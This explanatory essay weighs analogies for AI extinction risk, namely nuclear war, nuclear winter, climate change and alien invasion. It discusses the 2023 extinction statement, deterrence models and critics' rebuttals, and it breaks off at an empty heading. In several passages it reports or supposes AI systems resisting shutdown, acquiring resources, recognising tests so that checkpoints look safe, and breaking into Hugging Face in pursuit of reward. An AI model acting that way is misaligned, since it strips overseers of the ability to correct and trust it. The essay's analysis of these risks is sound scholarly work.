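# Nuclear War, Alien Invasion and Other Analogies for the Risk of AI Catastrophe

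## What it means to compare AI catastrophe with other threats

People who disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity often explain their position by comparing AI with another danger. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar, a technology policy analyst, has compared the same risk to an alien invasion. Governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war and almost nothing on repelling aliens, so the two comparisons give a newcomer opposite impressions of the risk. Some of that conflict is real, but some arises because the speakers are ranking threats by different measures or using comparisons for different purposes.

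People often compare AI catastrophe with other threats, partly because it is so hard to picture. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). His resignation also introduced millions of people to the odds that AI researchers quote to one another, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Someone who hears such a number for the first time wants something to compare it with. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that people have likened AI to nuclear fission, climate change, the human brain, the discovery of fire and a first meeting with aliens.

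### What would count as an AI catastrophe

From here on, an AI catastrophe means an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill a large share of humanity or permanently remove human control over the future. Extinction risk is narrower: the chance that an event kills every human being. Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls an event a catastrophe once AI kills millions, and it excludes from "existential risk" a world where AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), reserves "existential" for extinction, after finding that both people worried about AI and their critics switched between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential". A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes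 an existential catastrophe is informally called p(doom). A stricter definition of doom makes it less probable, so two people with different values of p(doom) may disagree only about what "doom" means.

One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants something terrible. Discussions of misuse most often concern biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known.

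The other route is loss of control to misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The system need not be hostile or conscious for this to happen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how it could come about. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, but many different goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour, so good conduct in training does not reveal which goal the system has acquired. Testing is of limited help because frontier systems can often tell a test from real use. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the system is also a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, people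 may be unable to correct it.

Experts differ greatly on how likely the second route is. Some call it implausible, according to ASIS International's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 specialists. In February 2026 those specialists judged that existing systems could not bring it about. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, though doing so is still far from taking control of the future from humans.

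The division into misuse and loss of control leaves some cases out. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort extinction scenarios by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In their "nobody" scenario, robots become the world economy's main producers and consumers, using land for solar panels to power machines becomes more profitable than farming it, and most of the remaining humans starve. This range of scenarios makes it hard to choose a single comparator, a better-known threat to compare AI with. Nuclear war, for example, fits the scenarios in which a state attacks its enemies but fits the starvation scenario badly.

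### Probability, severity and quality of evidence

A ranking can order threats by probability, severity or quality of evidence. Probability is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Quality of evidence is how far the estimates of probability and severity rest on observed cases and tested mechanisms rather than on argument and guesswork.

Ranking threats by probability can easily give a different order from ranking them by severity. Suppose threat A has a 1% chance this century of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone, and threat B has a 10% chance of killing 10 million. B is ten times as likely, but A would kill 800 times as many people. Multiplying probability by deaths gives expected deaths of 80 million for A and 1 million for B, so by that measure A is the bigger threat by a factor of 80.

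Suppose that B's 10% comes from a long historical record and A's 1% from a chain of reasoning on which sensible people differ a hundredfold. If the right figure for A is 0.01%, its expected deaths fall to 800,000, which is fewer than B's. The two are equal when A's probability is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Uncertainty about a probability does not by itself reduce the expected loss. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or almost zero should still act on about 1%. But weak evidence makes it much easier to doubt that 1% is the right average, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether such estimates are right.

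Comparing threats by expected deaths also leaves out outcomes that kill no one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes among its worst outcomes a permanent loss of human influence that people could survive in material comfort.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a real example of the multiplication in October 2026, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). There he explained why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is 0.001 times a world population of more than 8 billion, so the 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk by one thousandth of itself would save only about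 800,000 lives in expectation.

This calculation uses the full severity of the catastrophe but only the change in its probability, so the result is the same whether the risk starts at 30% or at 0.2%. It would also be the same for a defence against aliens that cut the chance of an invasion that killed everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The obvious objection is that the chance of such an invasion may be less than 0.1% to begin with. The calculation therefore cannot be used to decide how worried to be about AI, and Gowers does not use it that way. He says he joined because he does not know how worried he ought to be, and until recently he worried more about climate change.

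In *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell holds that a technology humanity could not be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk if there is even a 1% chance of developing it within a decade. He says such risks call for urgent investigation and precaution. One reader disputed the probability but not the severity, objecting that there was little or no evidence that such technology was near.

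What would better evidence look like? Sienicki and Sienicki break a route to extinction into stages: a hazardous process begins, has real effects, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and then defeats survival or recovery as well. Each step needs its own support. The Hugging Face break-in bears on the early stages and hardly at all on the last, and in general, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could kill everyone. (It does not follow that the last stages are improbable, only that nobody has observed them.)

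Some official assessments separate the harm AI has already done from the harm it could do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Chinese and international contributors, divides the non-military risks of advanced AI into five areas. It reports that crime, false information and failures of critical systems have already done considerable harm. Catastrophic risks, it says, could have far-reaching consequences, but the conditions that would trigger them remain poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, without waiting for a record of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early but may leave society exposed if they wait.

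### How an argument by analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the basic form of an argument from analogy. A known case S resembles a new case T in certain respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Known differences between the cases count as well as the similarities, and a difference that bears on the conclusion is called a disanalogy.

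Bartha's examples include an argument that the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid noted that the other planets resemble the Earth: they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Since the Earth supports life, he concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they may too. John Stuart Mill rejected the argument because so many potentially relevant facts about the other planets were unknown. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found it suggestive because Reid had claimed so little. Both responses apply to AI. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so very little is known about the new case, but an analogy that cannot support "AI will probably kill us" may still support "this deserves investigation". Bartha treats these as separate kinds of conclusion. The first is a matter of degree, while the second only has to pass an initial screening, and he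 warns against translating one into the other.

An analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are relevant to it, however many there are. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would infer from the way swans flock that congruent lines gather in groups. The philosopher Mary Hesse went further and required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things related look alike, so a computer program's lack of resemblance to a bomb is no objection to the nuclear comparison.

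Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid, and proposed an experiment to test the guess. People arguing about AI can't test a prediction of extinction this way, because no one would be left to read the result if it were correct.

### Estimating, conveying and refuting

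The most ambitious use of a comparison is to estimate a probability. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and a reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate it. An insurer pricing fire cover for a timber house can count fires among all houses or only among timber houses, and will get different answers. With AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and reasoning, repeats the critics' point that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but concedes that the past can tell us only so much. No human could ever have recorded a different rate. The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is decent evidence that the old natural causes of extinction are rare, but very little evidence about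 machines that did not exist during that time.

A commenter on another essay on the forum, *AI might kill everyone*, used a wider reference class, mammal species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of about one in 100,000 in any ten years. The commenter's own guess for humans was lower still, at one in ten million, while the essay puts the chance of doom at a few percent. The two sides disagree about whether AI makes the mammal record irrelevant, and arithmetic can't settle that.

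A comparison can also convey severity without estimating anything. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI could become a technology with destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons, which is a claim about the size of the damage. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) explicitly limits the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology to their consequences and excludes their physics. But listeners may take such a comparison to mean that AI catastrophe is as likely as nuclear war, or as well understood. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, does use nuclear war to compare probabilities, and his conclusion is reassuring. He says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is compatible with everything Hendrycks and colleagues claim about severity.

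The last use is to reduce an opponent's reasoning to absurdity by applying the same argument to a different threat and showing that the result is ridiculous. If "nobody can rule it out, and it would be terrible" were enough to justify a crash programme, it would justify one against invading aliens. Nobody wants that programme, so the reasoning is faulty. This can work even if aliens and AI have almost nothing in common, because the critic only needs the opponent's premises to fit both. The natural defence is to find a premise that is true of AI but not of aliens. A successful refutation defeats only that one argument, and the probability of an AI catastrophe still depends on the other evidence.

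People who take the risk seriously also argue by comparison. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues read him as discounting the threat on that ground. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The example shows that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, but it doesn't help us estimate how probable superintelligence is.

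## Nuclear war and the 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Much of the later argument over whether AI resembles nuclear war started as a defence of this statement or an attack on it.

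More than 300 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported the news that day. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the methods behind current AI. It also includes the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. Some signatories had worked on the other threats. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock is a climate scientist who has spent years studying the effects of nuclear war. Their names make it harder to dismiss the statement as AI researchers talking up their own field, although a disarmament diplomat has no special knowledge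 of AI, and few signatories could claim expertise in both AI and the threats it is compared to.

### What the signatories claimed

Read literally, the sentence is about priority. The priority a threat deserves depends on its probability, its severity and how much good extra effort would do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and the chance of nuclear war at 10% could therefore sign without contradiction.

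The 2023 statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI. Its signatories called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", which leaves open whether either would kill everyone. They gave no date, proposed no policy, and didn't say how AI would cause extinction.

The Center kept the statement short to make it easier for people to sign and discuss. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule would learn that Hinton and Altman were worried too, and that everyone else now knew it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement post, says the aim was to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming like cranks.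 Fewer people would probably have signed a statement that named a mechanism, because people who agree that a danger is serious often disagree about how it would unfold.

The same day, the Center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune reported a warning of threats "on par with" nuclear warfare. Both phrases compare the size of the dangers, which the statement itself does not do. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, stayed closer to the statement's wording, saying in the release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that the dangers of future AI needed the same level of effort.

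Rendall and colleagues treat the 2023 statement as testimony. They argue that because many of the signatories were leading experts independent of the industry, and because the stakes are so high, it would be foolish to ignore their warnings, even for someone who thinks they are probably unfounded. That seems right, but testimony can't supply a probability that the signatories did not give.

Similar lists have since become routine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) puts AI among "apocalyptic dangers" with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The Bulletin's board, which uses a symbolic clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself, set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The board still distinguished between the dangers, writing of the "risks of nuclear war" but of the "potential threat"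 of AI.

### What AI shares with the bomb

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for the nuclear comparison. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. The paper rejects comparisons with electricity or the printing press because they leave out the threat to national security. It argues that nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are better comparisons because each adds to a state's power and can also cause mass destruction.

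An AI catastrophe, like a nuclear war, could be irreversible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* describes runaway automation, and agents acting without regard for human goals, as "one-way doors". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that people who lose control of a rapidly improving AI may get no second attempt. AI may be worse than nuclear war in this respect, because the survivors of a nuclear war would still be in charge of rebuilding, whereas people who had lost control to AI would no longer have the means to repair the mistake.

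A second similarity is that scientists have warned about their own field. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place AI at a similar stage, with Hinton and Bengio among the worried pioneers. The story is a good warning against confident dismissal, but it is weaker as evidence of danger, because Szilard had a specific physical process in mind years before anyone could build the device, while the people who warn about AI still disagree about which process to fear.

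Rivalry between states is another point of comparison. The United States spent 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project because it wanted to be the first to build an atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a similar programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at most mental work. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already in such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could still start racing because it believes the Americans are, so comparing AI development to the nuclear arms race could help to cause a real race.

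Both technologies are also dual use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for peaceful or destructive purposes. Fission powers reactors and bombs, and the 2022 experiment with a drug-design system showed that AI can be used for both too.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence. The paper openly puts clarity and usefulness ahead of a precise fit, and leaves out chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards because using several frameworks would fragment the argument. This is sensible in a short paper, but it means that the popularity of the nuclear comparison is poor evidence of its accuracy, since people may choose it because their readers know it.

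### Where the likeness fails

Some of the differences make nuclear war the better-established danger. Nuclear states own thousands of warheads, physicists understand in detail what a warhead does to a city, and the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Analysts estimating the chance of nuclear war can start from arsenals, command systems and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but for AI extinction they have to start from arguments about what goals future systems might have. The bombing of Hiroshima also gave governments a shared understanding of the nuclear threat, which they don't have for AI.

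Other differences make AI harder to contain. The bomb began as a secret government project. Private companies lead in AI, and they make money from each improvement. No one sells warheads to the public, so a limit on warheads costs consumers nothing. A limit on AI could mean giving up medicines, software and wages, and the people who would lose by it include most of those whose consent a government needs. (Nuclear power is a commercial business, but a country can run reactors without owning a single bomb.)

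Fission weapons need rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that AI has its own bottleneck in advanced chips, which few companies can make, and propose tracking chips as governments track enriched uranium. They cite analyses in which the computing power used to build a model correlates at more than 95% with its performance on standard tests.

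The parallel between chips and uranium is useful but limited. Girish Sastry and co-authors, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and that copying a finished model has no nuclear equivalent. Someone who steals a model can run it on as many machines as they can find. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. If so, chip controls can delay the spread of superintelligence but cannot limit it the way controls on fissile material have limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

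The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a warhead has no goals. It does not try to prevent its own dismantling, and it stays where it is unless someone launches it. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival may pull ahead, or the competition may start a war. The third, that people may lose control to what they have built, is new. The nuclear comparison probably understates the risk from AI in this respect, but it overstates how strong the evidence for that risk is.

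### What researchers use the comparison for

Scholars keep comparing AI to nuclear weapons despite the many differences between them. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found 43. She sorted them into four groups by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

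The authors usually justify the comparison by saying that both technologies could cause harm on a vast scale, have both civilian and military uses, are strategically important and came from a scientific breakthrough. They say the comparison is limited because AI is software, progresses unusually fast, comes mainly from private companies and is hard to monitor. Most also refuse to call competition in AI as a whole an "arms race", because AI has uses across the economy and is not one kind of weapon.

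Hatz's central finding is that much of this work doesn't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing competition with very high stakes, including how AI competition differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors infer that no rival will accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord draws a different warning from the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project. If secrets leaked even from there, a leading AI project could not count on a long head start, and postponing safety research until just before powerful AI arrives would be unwise.

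The third use is to make bold proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people discussed handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body. They failed, but later writers can still cite them as a precedent for proposals such as an international monopoly over the computing power that AI needs.

Hatz makes a good case that critics can't discredit the comparison just by listing differences. An "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, may be a poor idea, but working out why teaches us something about AI. Her review has two limits, though. She included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so people who think the comparison is worthless hardly appear. The 43 works are also about how to govern AI, and none of the three uses helps us estimate how probable an AI catastrophe is. A government could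 learn a great deal from the Baruch Plan even if that probability were one in a million.

### Is there a path to extinction?

Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, answered the statement soon after it appeared, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They accept that flawed AI could cause millions of deaths, for example if a government gave it control of nuclear weapons, and that extinction by a superintelligence is possible. But they deny that this extinction risk deserves to be a global priority in line with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because they can find no realistic path to it.

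They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive, and then ask how one species has driven another to extinction. They name three ways: competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the environment. None of these fits AI as it stands. People supply AI with its electricity, metals and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and construction, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

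The essay grants superintelligence from the start, so the great progress of AI since 2023 does not refute it. Progress in robots and supply chains would count against it, as would a route to extinction that avoids the checkpoints.

But AI's dependence on people protects us only while it lasts, and governments and companies have strong incentives to end it, since an automated mine or factory is cheaper to run and an automated army may win a war. People could also be needed without being in charge. An AI system that kept humans alive for their labour would have removed human control over the future, which is a catastrophe even if nobody died.

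Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe three routes that bear directly on the checkpoints. In one, people gradually lose control of AI. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster, people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. People can see every checkpoint on this route but pass each one, because stopping there would be worse for them than going on. The essay shows that there would be chances to intervene, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone would take them.

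In another scenario, somebody deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. It hacks humanoid robots, uses them to make and spread biological weapons, and then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. The essay's argument is strongest against this scenario. An AI that killed its human suppliers before it had enough robots to replace them would soon lose electricity, so a system that aimed to survive would have to wait, which would give people time. This protection disappears if the system does not aim to survive, or if it is carrying out the orders of a person who wants everyone dead. The essay is about a "rogue" superintelligence, while the 2023 signatories wrote of extinction "from AI", which also covers people who use AI to make a pathogen.

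The third route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Power stations and other physical infrastructure would still have to be built, but people would have less time at each checkpoint, and a system able to recognise tests could make a checkpoint look safe when it was not.

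Richards and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on the path to extinction. They compare the case for acting on the risk of extinction from AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. They also ask why AI researchers who find the danger plausible have not stopped work. The comparison with the wager works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad. But the signatories did not mention infinite harm, and a person who thinks the probability is several percent can justify a high priority by multiplying that probability by a large but finite harm. The comparison is therefore fair only if the probability is tiny, and the evidence for that is the argument about checkpoints, so the second argument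 relies on the first.

The path from a nuclear launch order to a hundred million deaths is easy to trace, and AI has no equivalent. The path from those deaths to human extinction is much less certain, and experts dispute it, yet few people conclude that preventing nuclear war shouldn't be a priority. If priorities required a known path to extinction, nuclear war might not qualify either. It qualifies because it could kill so many people even without causing extinction. People who worry about AI could argue more often that AI catastrophes short of extinction are also reason enough to make the risk a priority.

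### Deterrence without a second strike

During the Cold War, each superpower kept enough protected weapons, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so attacking was suicidal. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD), and many credit it with preventing nuclear war. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that nothing similar would restrain an AI race.

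*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the objection. In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning the race to AGI is worth 100 to a developer, building the system costs 20, and the expected damage from a catastrophe is 500 for winner and loser alike. A developer that deploys first gets 100 − 20 − 500 = −420. A developer that holds back while its rival deploys gets −500, because the catastrophe threatens it anyway. Deploying is better by 80. If the expected damage were 5,000, deploying would still be better by 80, because the damage is subtracted in both cases.

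Under MAD, the damage does not cancel out, because a state suffers retaliation only if it launches. Fear of that damage therefore deters it from launching. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which developers rationally deploy at an expected loss. In the example, this region covers every prize worth between 20 and 520, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also concludes that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. Based on the model, possible remedies are to make developers liable for the damage or to share the winner's prize.

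The cancellation depends on assumptions that may be false, such as that the rival will deploy no matter what. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in China's case.

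The other assumption is that the danger is equally great whether one side races or both do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so the race itself adds to the risk. Suppose one side's restraint let the other proceed more carefully, cutting the expected damage from 500 to 350. Holding back would then yield −350, which is better than −420, so the fear of catastrophe would deter racing after all. This depends on how much one side's restraint lowers the danger, which no one has measured. The paper also questions whether the winner would take everything, since a decisive military advantage may require a very large lead, and competitors can shorten a lead by stealing the model.

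Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that AI has its own form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or about to lose control of it, has a strong incentive to sabotage the project first. It could bribe insiders, corrupt the training data, attack a data centre's cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb it. Defence is difficult because above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying them would make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state would try to gain such power if it expected sabotage. They propose stabilising this stand-off with measures borrowed from the Cold War, such as agreed steps of escalation, inspections and data centres far from cities.

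MAIM answers the claim that nothing could restrain an AI race, but it is a much weaker restraint than MAD. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the threatened response comes afterwards. Under MAIM a state must act beforehand, against a project that may look like ordinary commerce, and at a threshold nobody has defined. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. They think bombing would be more likely if AI were plainly improving explosively, but by then it might be too late.

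Neither arrangement deters accidents. MAD works by deterring leaders from choosing to launch, but no leader chooses to lose control of an AI. Threats can therefore discourage risky projects, but they cannot make a project safe once it is running.

MAD, which has no counterpart for AI, is also an unreliable safeguard. Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war so far has made societies complacent, although deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run. AI could make it fail sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might locate hidden submarines and missiles, which would make a disarming first strike thinkable. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command systems, and AI advisers could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would protect the weapons, but a government that feared losing them might still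 launch early. AI would then have caused a nuclear war, and comparing the severity of the two threats would make little sense.

### Slow harm: nuclear winter and climate change

The objections so far concern a sudden disaster, which is how most people picture nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat* (2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that comparing AI with the immediate effects of nuclear weapons revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War, which drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race. They propose nuclear winter as a better comparison. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. They suggest that AI is likewise disrupting connected systems in ways that are hard to foresee,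 beginning with disinformation, political polarisation and fake media.

This is a fair criticism of the headlines of May 2023, but it does not apply to the statement itself, because the signatories did not mention speed. Some of the scenarios that worry people most are gradual. For example, the erosion of control described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang does not involve an attack at any point.

Nuclear winter also resembles AI risk in that winning may not protect the winner. A country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, and so escaped retaliation, could still starve under the smoke of the cities it had burned. Likewise, winning a race to build a superintelligence would not save a country that couldn't control the system. MAD doesn't capture this, because in MAD the enemy punishes the attacker.

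The comparison is weaker in explaining how the harm would come about. Nuclear winter starts with a sudden and unmistakable war, and scientists can model each step from soot to cooling to failed crops. Nobody has a similar model of how disinformation would lead to mass death. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list are real, but the article's opening examples would become a catastrophe in the sense used here only if they combined with something else, such as a war that a distrustful public failed to prevent.

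Climate change is a more natural comparison for slow harm because it can happen without a war. Greenhouse gases come from activities that people find useful and companies find profitable, and nobody intends the damage. Each country gains from its own emissions but shares the harm with everyone else, so each is tempted to let others make the cuts. A gradual loss of control to AI could follow the same pattern, with every firm and ministry automating for good local reasons. In both cases, delay makes the change harder to reverse because economies come to depend on what they would have to give up.

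Richards and colleagues argue at length that attention to extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Few people would say that concern about the climate in 2100 distracts from tomorrow's heatwave. The analogy is imperfect, because burning less fuel addresses the cause of both the heatwave and the warming of 2100, while a rule against biased hiring software does nothing about a superintelligence. Some work, such as research into why AI systems produce the outputs they do, helps with both present harm and extinction risk, so the complaint doesn't apply to it. The complaint still has some force where the two problems compete for the same legislators' time.

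The most important differences between AI risk and climate change are in expert agreement and evidence. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, and their remaining disputes are mainly about how fast and how bad the warming will be, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether the central danger exists. Governments can justify acting on climate change with thermometer readings and a long record of carbon dioxide measurements. To justify acting on the risk of extinction from AI, they have to rely on arguments, misbehaviour in tests and a few incidents. Comparing AI with climate change therefore suggests more scientific agreement about AI than there is.

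Climate change and AI also differ in speed, and this difference works in the opposite direction. Warming takes decades, so scientists can check their forecasts against events and governments can correct their policies. Governments have still been slow. They signed the first United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and thirty years later global emissions were still rising. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would leave governments about a tenth of the time.

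## Alien invasion as a reason to dismiss the risk

Days after the 2023 statement appeared, Hodan Omaar replied in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (2023) that such preparation was as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion. The article came out with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy that belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington. Omaar admits that claims about the future are hard to refute, because something can be possible without being probable. So instead of trying to show that AI could not cause extinction, Omaar applies the signatories' reasoning to aliens and asks whether anyone would accept the result. The argument runs roughly as follows:

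1. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens may exist. There are billions of galaxies, each with perhaps billions of stars, and astronomers have found thousands of planets outside the solar system.
2. Some eminent scientists have warned that contact could be deadly. Stephen Hawking imagined advanced aliens "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach".
3. If expert belief in a possible and deadly threat were enough to make it a global priority, governments would have to prepare for an alien invasion as they do for pandemics.
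4. No government does so, and none should. Countries still explore space, and companies are free to build better spacecraft.
5. Expert belief in a possible and deadly threat from AI is therefore not enough either, and governments should not slow AI down because of it.

If steps 3 and 4 are true, the first half of the conclusion follows. The advice not to slow AI also needs the premise that the statement's signatories have no better reason than the one Omaar attributes to them.

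### Why nobody prepares for aliens

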